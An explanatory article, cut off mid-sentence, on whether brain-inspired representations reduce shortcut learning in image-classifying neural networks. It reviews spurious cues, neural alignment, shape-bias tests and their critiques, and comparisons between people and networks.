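# Whether brain-inspired representations reduce shortcut learning in neural networks

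## Shortcut learning and what counts as brain-inspired

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system solves its training task with a rule that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Neural networks, programs whose many numerical weights are learned from examples, are prone to it, and much of the research concerns networks that classify images. People recognise objects in many conditions where such networks fail, so some neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers hope to reduce shortcut learning by making networks more like the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) also lists reliance on shortcuts among the weaknesses of current AI perception and proposes reverse-engineering the sensory systems of animals as a remedy.

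### Cows on grass

Most photographs of cows also show grass. A network trained on them can reach high accuracy by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses this case and the opposite error, in which a network labels an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

Grass in this example is a *spurious cue*, an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. The animal's body supplies the *core features*, which are part of what "cow" means and keep predicting the label when conditions change. The *shortcut* is the network's decision rule, "answer cow if there is grass". A dataset can contain many spurious cues that a given network does not use.

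The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world, such as cows appearing on pasture, from those created by data collection, such as a photographer's signature appearing only on pictures of one class. Collecting more photographs at random could weaken the signature's correlation with the class, but cows would still tend to appear on pasture. The survey also points out that a feature's relevance depends on the task. If the same pictures were labeled by habitat, the grass would be the core feature and the cow the spurious cue.

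Geirhos and colleagues illustrated shortcut learning with a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. This failure cannot be detected with a test set drawn from the same source as the training set, because location and shape both predict the correct label there.

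### Why training finds shortcuts

Training by gradient descent changes the weights in small steps to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut learning requires both a shortcut in the data and a training procedure that learns it. Standard training readily learns shortcuts because any feature that separates the labels lowers the loss, even if it has little to do with the object. Once a network uses grass to separate most cows from most other things, the loss is already low, so further training does little to make it use horns and legs. Gradient descent also favours simple functions, so the network tends to learn easy cues first.

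Which cues are easy for a network to learn is partly an empirical question. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and the networks still adopted them in a fairly regular order, such as colour before orientation. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) made the shortcut cue less predictive than the core feature, but a standard image network still preferred the shortcut when it covered enough pixels. Any proposed fix therefore has to account for networks using a shortcut such as grass even when the core feature is better evidence.

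The preference can change, though. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the training images were collages of two tiles, each of which predicted the label. A network with standard activation functions (the non-linear step inside each unit) was prone to a shortcut, but other activation functions could steer learning towards either tile. This changed which cue the network used but did not eliminate shortcut learning. More data can also help, but not reliably. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) argue that extra data makes a network abandon a simple shortcut only when the improvement in fit outweighs the added complexity of the rule. In other regimes, they argue, extra data lets the network learn complex cues that are just as unreliable.

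Geirhos and colleagues group the influences on what a network learns into architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. A brain-inspired method has to act through at least one of these.

### The visual pathway and how researchers record from it

Visual signals enter the cortex through the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain. V1 preserves the layout of the retina, and many of its neurons respond to short line segments at a particular orientation. The *ventral stream*, the pathway most involved in recognising objects, runs from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* describes how neurons further along this pathway respond to larger parts of the visual field and to more complex forms, up to whole objects and faces in the front part of IT.

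IT is the main reason to hope that brain data might help. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, IT responses are selective for an object's identity and tolerant of changes in position, scale, pose and background. The grass detector lacks this tolerance of background. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) describe a rapid, largely one-way cascade of computations ending in IT, but add that the algorithm remains poorly understood. Researchers can still try to copy IT's responses without knowing the algorithm.

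Not every visual area discounts the background. Epstein and Baker (2019), in *Scene perception in the human brain*, review three regions that respond selectively to scenes and represent features such as spatial layout: the parahippocampal place area, the retrosplenial complex and the occipital place area. Training a network to match these regions might well make it encode pasture better, so it matters which part of the brain the data come from.

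How researchers obtained the data also matters. Electrodes record electrical spikes from individual neurons with millisecond timing, but usually from a modest number of cells. Calcium imaging records a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron fires. It is slower and its noise varies more, but it covers far more cells at once. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works in people without surgery. It tracks changes in blood oxygen over seconds, and each voxel, the smallest unit of the image, averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Mineault and colleagues note that a wide variety of models can account for fMRI data equally well, so such data only loosely constrain what a network learns.

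The datasets are small by machine learning standards. Among the experiments that Mineault and colleagues tabulate, one used the responses of about 8,000 mouse V1 neurons to 5,100 images, and another used the responses of 188 macaque IT neurons to 2,880 images.

### Three routes to a brain-inspired network

The most direct route changes the loss function. The network sees images for which recordings exist, and training minimises a sum:

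total loss = task loss + λ × brain loss

In *neural alignment*, the task loss penalises wrong labels. The brain loss penalises a mismatch between the network's internal activity and the recorded brain responses to the same images, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. Any benefit has to come from the brain loss being lower for some internal representations than for others, because it does not explicitly penalise using grass as a cue.

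Another approach builds brain-like circuitry into the architecture, for instance a first stage whose filters resemble V1 neurons. Such a network may need no recordings during training, because its design already incorporates knowledge of the brain. Architecture can prevent a particular shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut in their stars-and-moons task, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image. V1-like filters may not prevent a network from relying on grass to recognize a cow, since they respond to edges in the pasture as well as edges on the cow.

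The remaining route changes the training data. Instead of shuffled, sharp photographs, some researchers train networks on video from infants' head-mounted cameras, or on images that start blurred and gradually sharpen, as a baby's vision does. These networks count as brain-inspired because their training resembles the course of human visual experience, even if it includes no neural recordings.

### Scoring similarity to the brain

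Whichever route they take, researchers usually check how brain-like the result is, and they do it in two main ways.

One way to measure how closely a network's representations match the brain's is linear prediction. Experimenters show the same images to an animal and to the network, then fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each neuron's responses. The score is how well this sum predicts responses to images left out of the fit, often as a share of the variance not due to the neuron's own noise. The other way is to compare similarity matrices. Experimenters compute how similar the responses to each pair of *n* images are, which gives an *n* × *n* table for the brain and another for the network. The score is the agreement between the two tables. This method doesn't require matching units to neurons.

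Neither score shows which information the network uses to answer. A weighted sum can pick out units that respond to cow shapes even if the final layer relies on units that respond to grass. This is a realistic concern, since Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, cite evidence that networks often learn the core features even when they favour the spurious ones. A brain that groups the test images by animal and a network that groups them by ground cover can also produce the same similarity matrix if every cow stands on grass and nothing else does.

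Linear brain-similarity scores also depend on the test images. Mineault and colleagues caution that studies predicting the responses of visual neurons have mostly tested on images similar to those used for fitting, which is a best case. A high brain-similarity score, like a high benchmark score, may therefore not hold for different kinds of images.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Papers on brain-inspired networks often report gains in "robustness". The word covers at least three measurements:

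- *Adversarial robustness* is accuracy on images altered by small perturbations that someone has computed to cause errors.
- *Corruption robustness* is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and the like.
- *Reliance on a spurious cue* is how far the answers depend on something like grass. Measuring it requires images in which the cue and the label come apart.

Attacks and corruptions normally leave the cow on its pasture. A blurred cow on grass is still on grass.

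Suppose a classifier labels a picture "cow" when its greenness score is above 0.175. The score is the amount by which green exceeds the mean of red and blue, averaged over all pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1. Suppose also that pasture scenes score about 0.30 and beach scenes about 0.05. An attacker who can change each colour value by at most 0.03 can move the score by at most 0.06, which is too little to change the label of a typical pasture or beach picture. Random noise nearly cancels out over tens of thousands of pixels, and blur barely changes an average, though heavy fog or snow would have a larger effect. This classifier is therefore more robust to adversarial attacks and several common corruptions than a network that depends on fine texture, but it fails to recognise cows on beaches.

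Real networks show part of the same pattern. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, the standard defence against attacks, which adds computed perturbations to the training images. They pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. The relative drop was 18.9% for one of these networks, compared with 9.7% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The effect depended on the kind of attack used in training. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall length of the perturbation, had a larger drop than the ordinary networks. So did five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each input value.

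Their analysis of a linear model explains the difference. If θ is the vector of weights and ε the attacker's budget, then

worst-case error = |ordinary error| + ε‖θ‖

where the right way to measure the size of θ depends on the type of attack. Take a core feature and a spurious feature that are near copies of each other. A weight of 1 on the core feature alone gives θ a Euclidean length of 1. A weight of ½ on each gives almost the same predictions and a length of about 0.71. Against an ℓ2 attack, for which Euclidean length is the right measure, using the spurious feature thus cuts the attacker's effect by nearly a third. Against an ℓ∞ attack the measure is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so the spurious feature brings no advantage unless its values have a larger scale.

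Moayeri and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the greenness example, giving the training images of a ten-class dataset a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class. When the tint was related to the class in the same way at test time, a stronger correlation produced higher accuracy under attack. Their experiments do not show a gain on corrupted images, where accuracy stayed roughly proportional to ordinary accuracy across the networks.

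I would be wrong to conclude from this that adversarial robustness always costs something in reliance on cues.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that ℓ∞ perturbations of the training data lower reliance on the spurious feature when its correlation with the label is only moderate, or when the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. Their results concern linear classifiers and synthetic data, so they show that adversarial robustness can accompany either more or less reliance on the spurious feature, but not how often each happens with photographs. A gain in adversarial robustness is therefore poor evidence that a network relies less on a spurious feature such as a grass background.

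### The question in testable form

Testing whether brain-inspired representations reduce shortcut learning means comparing how much the same network relies on a spurious cue with the brain-derived ingredient, without it, and with a shuffled control.

For neural alignment, this means training three networks on the same pictures of cows, mostly on grass. The first has only the task loss. The second, the aligned network, also has the brain loss, with each recording paired with the image that evoked it. The third, the *shuffled control*, has the same losses and recordings, but the recordings are assigned to the wrong images. Shuffling preserves the overall statistics of the neural data but removes the information about how the brain responded to each picture. If the shuffled network improves as much as the aligned one, the additional constraint on the weights explains the improvement, and the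 brain's representation of cows does not.

The other two routes have no recordings to shuffle, so they need different controls. A fair control for built-in circuitry is a first stage of the same size whose filters lack the V1-like arrangement. For infant-like training, a fair control is a network that sees the same images in a scrambled order, or the same number of images from an ordinary source.

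All the networks are then tested on images of cows away from grass, where the cue points to the wrong label. Their accuracy on these images is their *conflict accuracy*. The gap between accuracy on grass and accuracy off grass is also informative, but it can mislead on its own, because a network can also narrow the gap by getting worse at cows on grass.

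## How reliance on shortcuts is measured

Researchers measure shortcut reliance either by testing a network on examples where the cue no longer predicts the label and recording its outputs, or by degrading the cue and recording how far accuracy falls. Some also inspect maps of the pixels that influenced an output. These methods can produce different results for the same network, so a claim that brain data reduced shortcut learning depends partly on which method the experimenters chose.

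### Matched and conflict accuracy

The most direct method compares conflict accuracy with accuracy on a matched set, in which the cue points to the right label (such as cows on grass). Some studies call the difference the Match–Mismatch gap.

With only two labels, every error on the conflict set is a choice of the cue's label, but with more labels, an error can also be some other wrong answer. Suppose camels usually stand on sand in the training data, and two networks each classify 100 pictures of cows in the desert. The first answers "cow" 50 times, "camel" 45 times and something else 5 times, while the second answers "cow" 50 times, "camel" 5 times and something else 45 times. Both have a conflict accuracy of 50%, but only the first network's errors are mostly the label associated with sand. The *rate of choosing the cue's label* shows this difference, at 45% for the first network and 5%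 for the second. This measure is useful for brain-aligned networks because an extra loss term can make a network worse at recognition in general, which lowers conflict accuracy for reasons unrelated to the cue.

### Worst-group accuracy

Many datasets have more than one kind of conflict. In Waterbirds, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses as its running example, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious cue. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any of them. Here is an invented result:

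| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 480 | 475 | 99% |
| Landbird on land | 480 | 475 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Overall accuracy is 97%, conflict accuracy is 55% and worst-group accuracy is 40%. The last figure matters most to someone who needs to find waterbirds on land.

Worst-group accuracy is also the noisiest measure, since a single picture changes it by five percentage points in this example. A group can be hard for reasons unrelated to the background, for instance if its birds are small, so the figure is more useful for comparing networks than on its own. Worst-group accuracy also requires someone to label the cue in every test image, which limits it to cues that people have already thought of.

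### Cue-conflict tests and the shape-bias score

The best-known test uses images in which shape and texture suggest different objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made these images by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Human participants saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons.

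They first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But these look very different from the training photographs, and that alone could explain the failure. Style transfer keeps the image statistics closer to those of a photograph.

The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

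People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, scored 22.1%.

A network that sees 1,200 such images and gives 240 shape answers, 720 texture answers and 240 other answers has a shape bias of 240/(240 + 720), or 25%. A network that gives 12 shape answers, 3 texture answers and 1,185 other answers has a shape bias of 12/(12 + 3), or 80%, although it recognised one of the two cues in only 1.25% of the images.

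Guessing evenly among 16 categories would give about 75 shape answers and 75 texture answers, for a shape bias of 50%. In *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) found that an untrained copy of AlexNet, an early CNN, had a shape bias of 46.6%, higher than a trained ResNet-50, although it gave the shape answer on only 5.75% of images. They propose a different score, the square root of the product of shape bias and the share of all images that get a shape answer. In the example above, the first network then scores 0.22 and the second 0.09, which is a more sensible order. Among more than 100 trained networks they examined, where shape bias was higher, the loss of texture answers contributed at least as much as the gain in shape answers. No network gave the shape answer on more than 52.5% of the images.

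### Where the preference for texture comes from

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the bias toward texture came from the training data. They retrained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label. Shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. They suggested that networks trained on ordinary ImageNet rely on local texture as a shortcut because it is enough to solve the task.

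In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith looked for the part of training responsible for texture bias. They first trained networks directly on conflict images, labeled by either shape or texture. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made of many copies of a smaller letter. The networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so nothing in a CNN prevents it from learning shape.

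Hermann and colleagues then varied the random changes (augmentations) that standard training makes to each photograph. The usual recipe crops out a random part of the picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, which often cuts the outline but leaves the texture. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Another ResNet-50 reached 62.2% after training for three times as long on random crops that covered at least 64% of the picture, with strong colour distortion, blur and noise added. Its score was higher than the usual recipe's both because shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of images and because texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. However, its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 71.1% compared with 76.6%.

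CORnet-S, a network built to match the structure and responses of the primate ventral stream, had a much lower shape bias of 20.3%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50.

The same work gives a reason not to replace these tests with a check of whether a simple classifier can read the core feature from a network's internal activity. A linear classifier applied to a late stage of the centre-cropped ResNet-50 identified the shape in 66% of the conflict images, but the network itself gave the shape answer for 16%. The network therefore mostly did not use the shape information available in its internal activity.

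### How fragile the score is

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, corrected this imbalance without retraining anything. They took one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and edited only the test images:

| Test images | Shape bias | Shape answers, % of all images | Texture answers, % of all images |
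|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14 | 52 |
| Background masked | 66.3% | 44 | 22 |
| Masked, object at half size | 87.7% | 50 | 7 |
| Masked, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38 | 5 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. Shrinking favours shape because halving an object's width and height leaves a quarter of its textured area but half the length of its outline. Because shape bias is a ratio, it rose slightly between half and quarter size even though the network recognised far fewer shapes, as the bottom row shows. Blurring the test images also raises shape bias.

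Earlier experimenters, including Geirhos and his coauthors, confined textures to an object's silhouette and still found a texture bias. Wolff and Wolff reply that a filled silhouette loses the contours inside the object, such as the line of a leg across a body, whereas style transfer preserves them.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, got a similar result with a different procedure, a test that psychologists use with children. The network receives an anchor image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. The experimenters then check which of the two produces internal activity closer to the anchor's. As they faded the background texture to white, shape bias rose in every network. For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, it rose from 2% to slightly above 50%. An untrained ResNet-50 was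 also strongly shape-biased, which is hard to explain if the score reflects learned knowledge of objects. Overlapping pixels could explain it, since the anchor and its shape match had the same outline in the same place, but scores were still above chance after the experimenters moved the objects to random positions.

People and networks still differ, because people chose the shape on the original, unbalanced images. But the "22% shape bias" figure depends on the particular set of images as well as on the network.

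### A 2026 critique and a proposed replacement

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to both the pictures and the scoring. Style transfer gives no control over how much of each cue ends up in the image. In one picture, for example, elephant texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable. People often disagreed when asked to name the textures. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes.

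They note that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. They also object to restricting the labels. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, and the test allows only "cat" and "dog", the network gets credit for recognizing a cat even though its first choice was "rabbit". With restricted labels, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the right shape in 20% of the conflict images on average, compared with only 4% when all labels were allowed.

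Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue in its own cleaned-up picture. Ten categories are ones that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten are ones that people recognise by texture, such as brain coral. For each picture the experimenters find the rank *r* of the right label among all the network's labels, and then average:

shape sensitivity = mean of 1/*r* over the shape pictures

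Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three pictures give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. The two values measure how well the network recognises each cue, and their ratio can still measure its preference between them.

Kim and colleagues tested twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s. On the older conflict images, these networks preferred shape much more than before. On REFINED-BIAS, their preference did not change significantly, and they became no more sensitive to either cue. A brain-aligned network that has become more resistant to attacks might therefore gain shape bias on the standard test without recognising shapes any better.

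Part of the case for the new benchmark is that its results match what its designers expected each training method to do, which is somewhat circular. The benchmark also presents the cues in separate pictures, so it measures what a network can recognise from each cue alone, but not which cue it follows when the cues conflict. A conflict test is still needed for that.

### Suppressing a cue

Suppression tests measure a network's reliance on one cue without putting it in conflict with another. Experimenters degrade that cue, leave the rest of the picture as intact as they can, and divide the network's accuracy on the altered pictures by its accuracy on the originals. In pictures of cows, for example, they could replace the pasture with plain grey.

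Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used this method to challenge the original claim. They also criticise the icons in the 2018 experiment, which were silhouettes and may have nudged people towards shape. Their own twenty participants chose from written names. To suppress texture they smoothed surfaces with a filter that largely spares edges. To suppress shape they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, with a coarse grid for the overall outline and a fine one for local parts. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained:

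| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

These results are evidence against the idea that ResNet-50 needs fine texture to recognise objects. They are less decisive about whether it relies more on shape or texture, because the two image changes were not equally strong. By the experimenters' measurements, smoothing left roughly half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The experimenters acknowledge that shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. Most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

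Suppression can also fail to reveal a shortcut. If a network can recognise a cow from either the grass or the body, removing the grass barely lowers its accuracy, because the body is enough. The same network may still label a cow on sand as a camel, an error that only a conflict set would reveal.

It is unclear whether texture counts as a spurious cue. A cat's fur is arguably part of what the label means, unlike the grass behind a cow, even if it fails for the hairless cat that *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* gives as an example. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks on aerial images, the networks relied much more on texture, which seems reasonable for fields and residential areas. A higher shape bias is therefore only indirect evidence of less shortcut learning, and it is of little use for judging reliance on backgrounds.

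### Attention maps

Attention maps, or saliency maps, colour each pixel by its estimated influence on the network's answer. The network may still be using the pasture even when the map is centred on the cow.

These maps are weak evidence of what a network relies on, partly because they show which areas of an image influence its answer but not which features it uses there. On a masked cat with elephant skin, the shape and the texture occupy the same pixels, so a network that answers "cat" and one that answers "elephant" could produce nearly the same map. Units deep in a CNN also respond to wide areas of the image, so activity located over a cow can carry information about the grass around it. A map made from a cow on grass also doesn't show how the network would classify a cow on a beach. Maps are more useful for finding possible shortcuts to test. If they repeatedly highlight a photographer's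 signature in the corner, the experimenters know which conflict set to build next.

### Predictiveness and availability

According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, whether a network uses a cue depends on both the cue's *predictiveness* and its *availability*. Predictiveness is how reliably the cue indicates the training label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input, which depends on factors such as the cue's size in the image.

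The researchers generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, so that they could vary each feature's predictiveness and availability separately. They set how often each number's sign matched the label, and made a feature more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. After training, they tested the network on a grid of combinations, including many in which the two features disagreed, and computed a reliance score from how closely its answers followed each feature. They then subtracted the score of the statistically optimal classifier, because some use of a secondary cue can be rational and only the excess counts as shortcut bias.

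When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. They also preferred a less predictive feature if it was sufficiently more available, as with the shortcuts that covered many pixels. This bias toward available features grew with the number of layers and was small in networks without non-linear units.

A mathematical analysis of a simple two-layer network gives the exchange rate. The network's output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

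*a* × *μ*

where *a* is the amplification of the feature and *μ* is the distance of its class averages from the decision boundary, which rises with predictiveness. For a core feature that is right 90% of the time *μ* is about 1.28, and for a shortcut that is right 85% of the time it is about 1.04. On this formula the shortcut takes over once its amplification is 1.24 times that of the core feature. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the figure illustrates the trade-off and shouldn't be read as a prediction for real networks.

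The researchers found the same pattern in photographs. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on Waterbirds images in which the bird was 99% predictive of the label, and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, matched accuracy rose and conflict accuracy fell, both by far more than they would for an optimal classifier. Conflict accuracy recovered when the researchers enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour. Wolff and Wolff had earlier found that a network's preferences among simple colours, shapes and textures followed the number of pixels each one occupied, and reversed when they swapped the sizes.

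Neural alignment does not change the training photographs, so grass predicts "cow" as well as before. If the method works, it presumably changes availability, by making the animal's body easier to extract or the grass harder to extract.

### What a convincing test must contain

A convincing test of a brain-based method needs all of the following:

- **A known spurious cue.** The experimenters should control how often it accompanies the label in training and confirm that an ordinary network relies on it. Otherwise there is no reliance to reduce. A background or an added tint is a better choice than texture, whose status is in dispute.
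- **A conflict set.** It should contain enough images in every group, and the results should include matched accuracy and the rate of choosing the cue's label. The images should be free of noise and attacks, so that a gain in robustness cannot pass for lower reliance on the cue.
- **A shuffled control.** It should get the same weight on the brain loss and the same tuning effort as the aligned network.
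- **A strong ordinary baseline.** Augmentation and longer training took ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2% shape bias without any brain data. A brain-aligned network that scored 40% on the same images would beat the default recipe and still lose to blur, noise and gentler cropping.

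## Comparing people, animals and existing networks

Researchers can check two assumptions behind brain-inspired networks without training a network on brain data. One is that brains avoid shortcuts. The other is that existing networks that are more similar to brains rely less on spurious cues.

### People who overlook a better cue

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background, arranged in five straight segments. Each category had its own shape, defined by the layout of the segments. The number, size and colour of the patches varied from image to image, so memorising pictures would not work.

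Each figure also contained a second cue. Depending on the experiment, this was a patch of a certain colour at a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. In one version of each experiment, shape and the second cue both predicted the category perfectly. In the other version, the second cue was still perfect, but 20% of the training images had their segments scattered at random and so had no useful shape. Someone who used only shape could get at most 84% of the training images in that version right (the 80% with a shape, plus a fifth of the rest by guessing), compared with 100% for someone who used only the second cue.

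Twenty-five people took part in each version. They saw each image for one second, chose a category and found out whether they were right. After every 60 training images, they classified 40 test images without feedback. Some test images had both cues, some only the shape and some only the second cue. The rest were conflict images, with the shape of one category and the second cue of another. Guessing would give 20% accuracy.

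When the cues were equally predictive, average accuracy on images with both cues ranged from 70% to 89% across the four experiments. In the patch, segment and size experiments, people followed shape on the conflict images and scored at chance on the second cue alone (20% to 24%). Making the second cue more predictive than shape did not help them notice it; they still scored between 18% and 24%.

The exception was overall colour. When the two cues were equally predictive, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more predictive, 7 relied mainly on shape and 18 on colour. Almost nobody learned both cues, although a statistically ideal learner would have.

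Shape might simply have distracted people from the other cues, so Malhotra and colleagues removed it. New groups of ten people each saw 500 training images in which only one cue predicted the category:

| Cue that always predicted the category | What people used when shape was 80% predictive | Accuracy when there was no useful shape |
|---|---|---|
| Place and colour of one patch | Shape | 17% |
| Colour of one segment | Shape | 21% |
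| Average patch size | Shape | 52% |
| Colour of the whole figure | Colour (18 people) or shape (7 people) | 99% |

Other groups knew in advance which cue to look for, saw each image for three seconds and could earn more money. They still performed at chance when the cue was the patch or the segment. Poor eyesight probably doesn't explain this, because people in a pilot study could remember the position of a single patch to within about a quarter of its width. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that limited memory is the cause. To discover which segment colour matters, a person has to remember five colours and compare them with those in earlier figures.

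### What the networks learned

The networks behaved very differently. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on the same figures did well on the second cue alone, even when shape was equally predictive. On the conflict images, it identified shape at or below chance. When the second cue was more predictive, the network relied on it almost entirely. It also learned all four cues when there was no useful shape. Two other convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, showed the same pattern. These results fit an earlier experiment by the same group, in which networks used a single informative pixel.

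Malhotra and colleagues then further trained a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on Stylized-ImageNet, the dataset that raises shape bias. They let all its weights change in one run and froze 49 of its 50 layers in another, so that only the final layer, which takes a weighted sum of the network's features, could learn. Both networks recognised shape better than the ordinary one had, but they still followed the second cue when it was more predictive.

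The frozen network is the most relevant case for brain-inspired methods. Its features were fixed after training that favoured shape, yet they contained enough information about the other cues for the final layer to rely on those cues more than on shape. Neural alignment also changes a network's features, so making a cow's shape easier to extract may not be enough if the grass is still easy to extract.

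The comparison between people and networks was not entirely even. People saw 300 training images, while the networks trained repeatedly on 2,000 images until their loss stopped falling. The participants also had a lifetime of experience identifying objects by shape. Malhotra and colleagues accept that they did not control for every difference, and that with much more practice some people might switch to a cue such as patch size.

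Their results support the claim that people resist some shortcuts that networks take, but they don't show which part of the brain is responsible. If the resistance comes from limits on memory and attention, recordings from V1 or IT may not reflect it, and a network trained to match those recordings wouldn't acquire it.

### Shortcuts in animals and people

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that navigated a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because their colour vision is crude at best, but they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story's only source is a personal communication about events decades earlier.

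The review *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* describes a better documented case. Minini and Jeffery trained rats to choose between a square and a triangle that differed in brightness in the lower part of the rat's view. The rats could earn the reward by comparing brightness alone, although they did not rely exclusively on such cues. Gaffan and Simpson instead changed one of the two scenes on every trial, which forced rats to use the shapes of the objects. As with networks, what the rats had to learn depended on the cues available in training.

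People also use backgrounds. Early experiments with line drawings found that people detect a fire hydrant faster and more accurately on a street than in an unlikely place. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* notes the criticism that these experiments ignored response bias, because someone who sees a street may say "hydrant" without having seen one. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, add that some researchers had trouble replicating the effect. Later experiments asked people to name objects instead of choosing between given answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely but doesn't rule out guesses based on the scene. *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* describes one in which people saw a colour picture for only 80 milliseconds. Overall, this literature finds that people recognise objects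 faster and more accurately in scenes where they belong.

People can sometimes guess what an object is without seeing it. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the objects in ImageNet photographs and asked volunteers to choose among 127 categories. The volunteers were right 18.4% of the time, while random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. AlexNet scored 41.7%. When the pictures showed only the object, people scored 81.3% and AlexNet scored 75.3%.

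The result for backgrounds overstates how much an ordinary network relies on backgrounds, because Zhu and colleagues trained that AlexNet on pictures with the objects blacked out. In a version of the experiment with 1,000 categories, an AlexNet trained on whole photographs scored 3.8% on backgrounds alone, while one trained on backgrounds scored 14.4%.

Using the background is a mistake only when it overrides clear evidence from the object. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that people are much less affected than networks when the usual context is missing. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, examined this with household objects in simulated apartments. Some objects were in their usual places, while others floated in the air, sat in the wrong room or were up to four times their normal size. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and typed a name for the object.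 Bomatter and colleagues describe human recognition as robust to large changes in context.

They also built a network that uses context in a similar way. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object together with its surroundings, then combines them:

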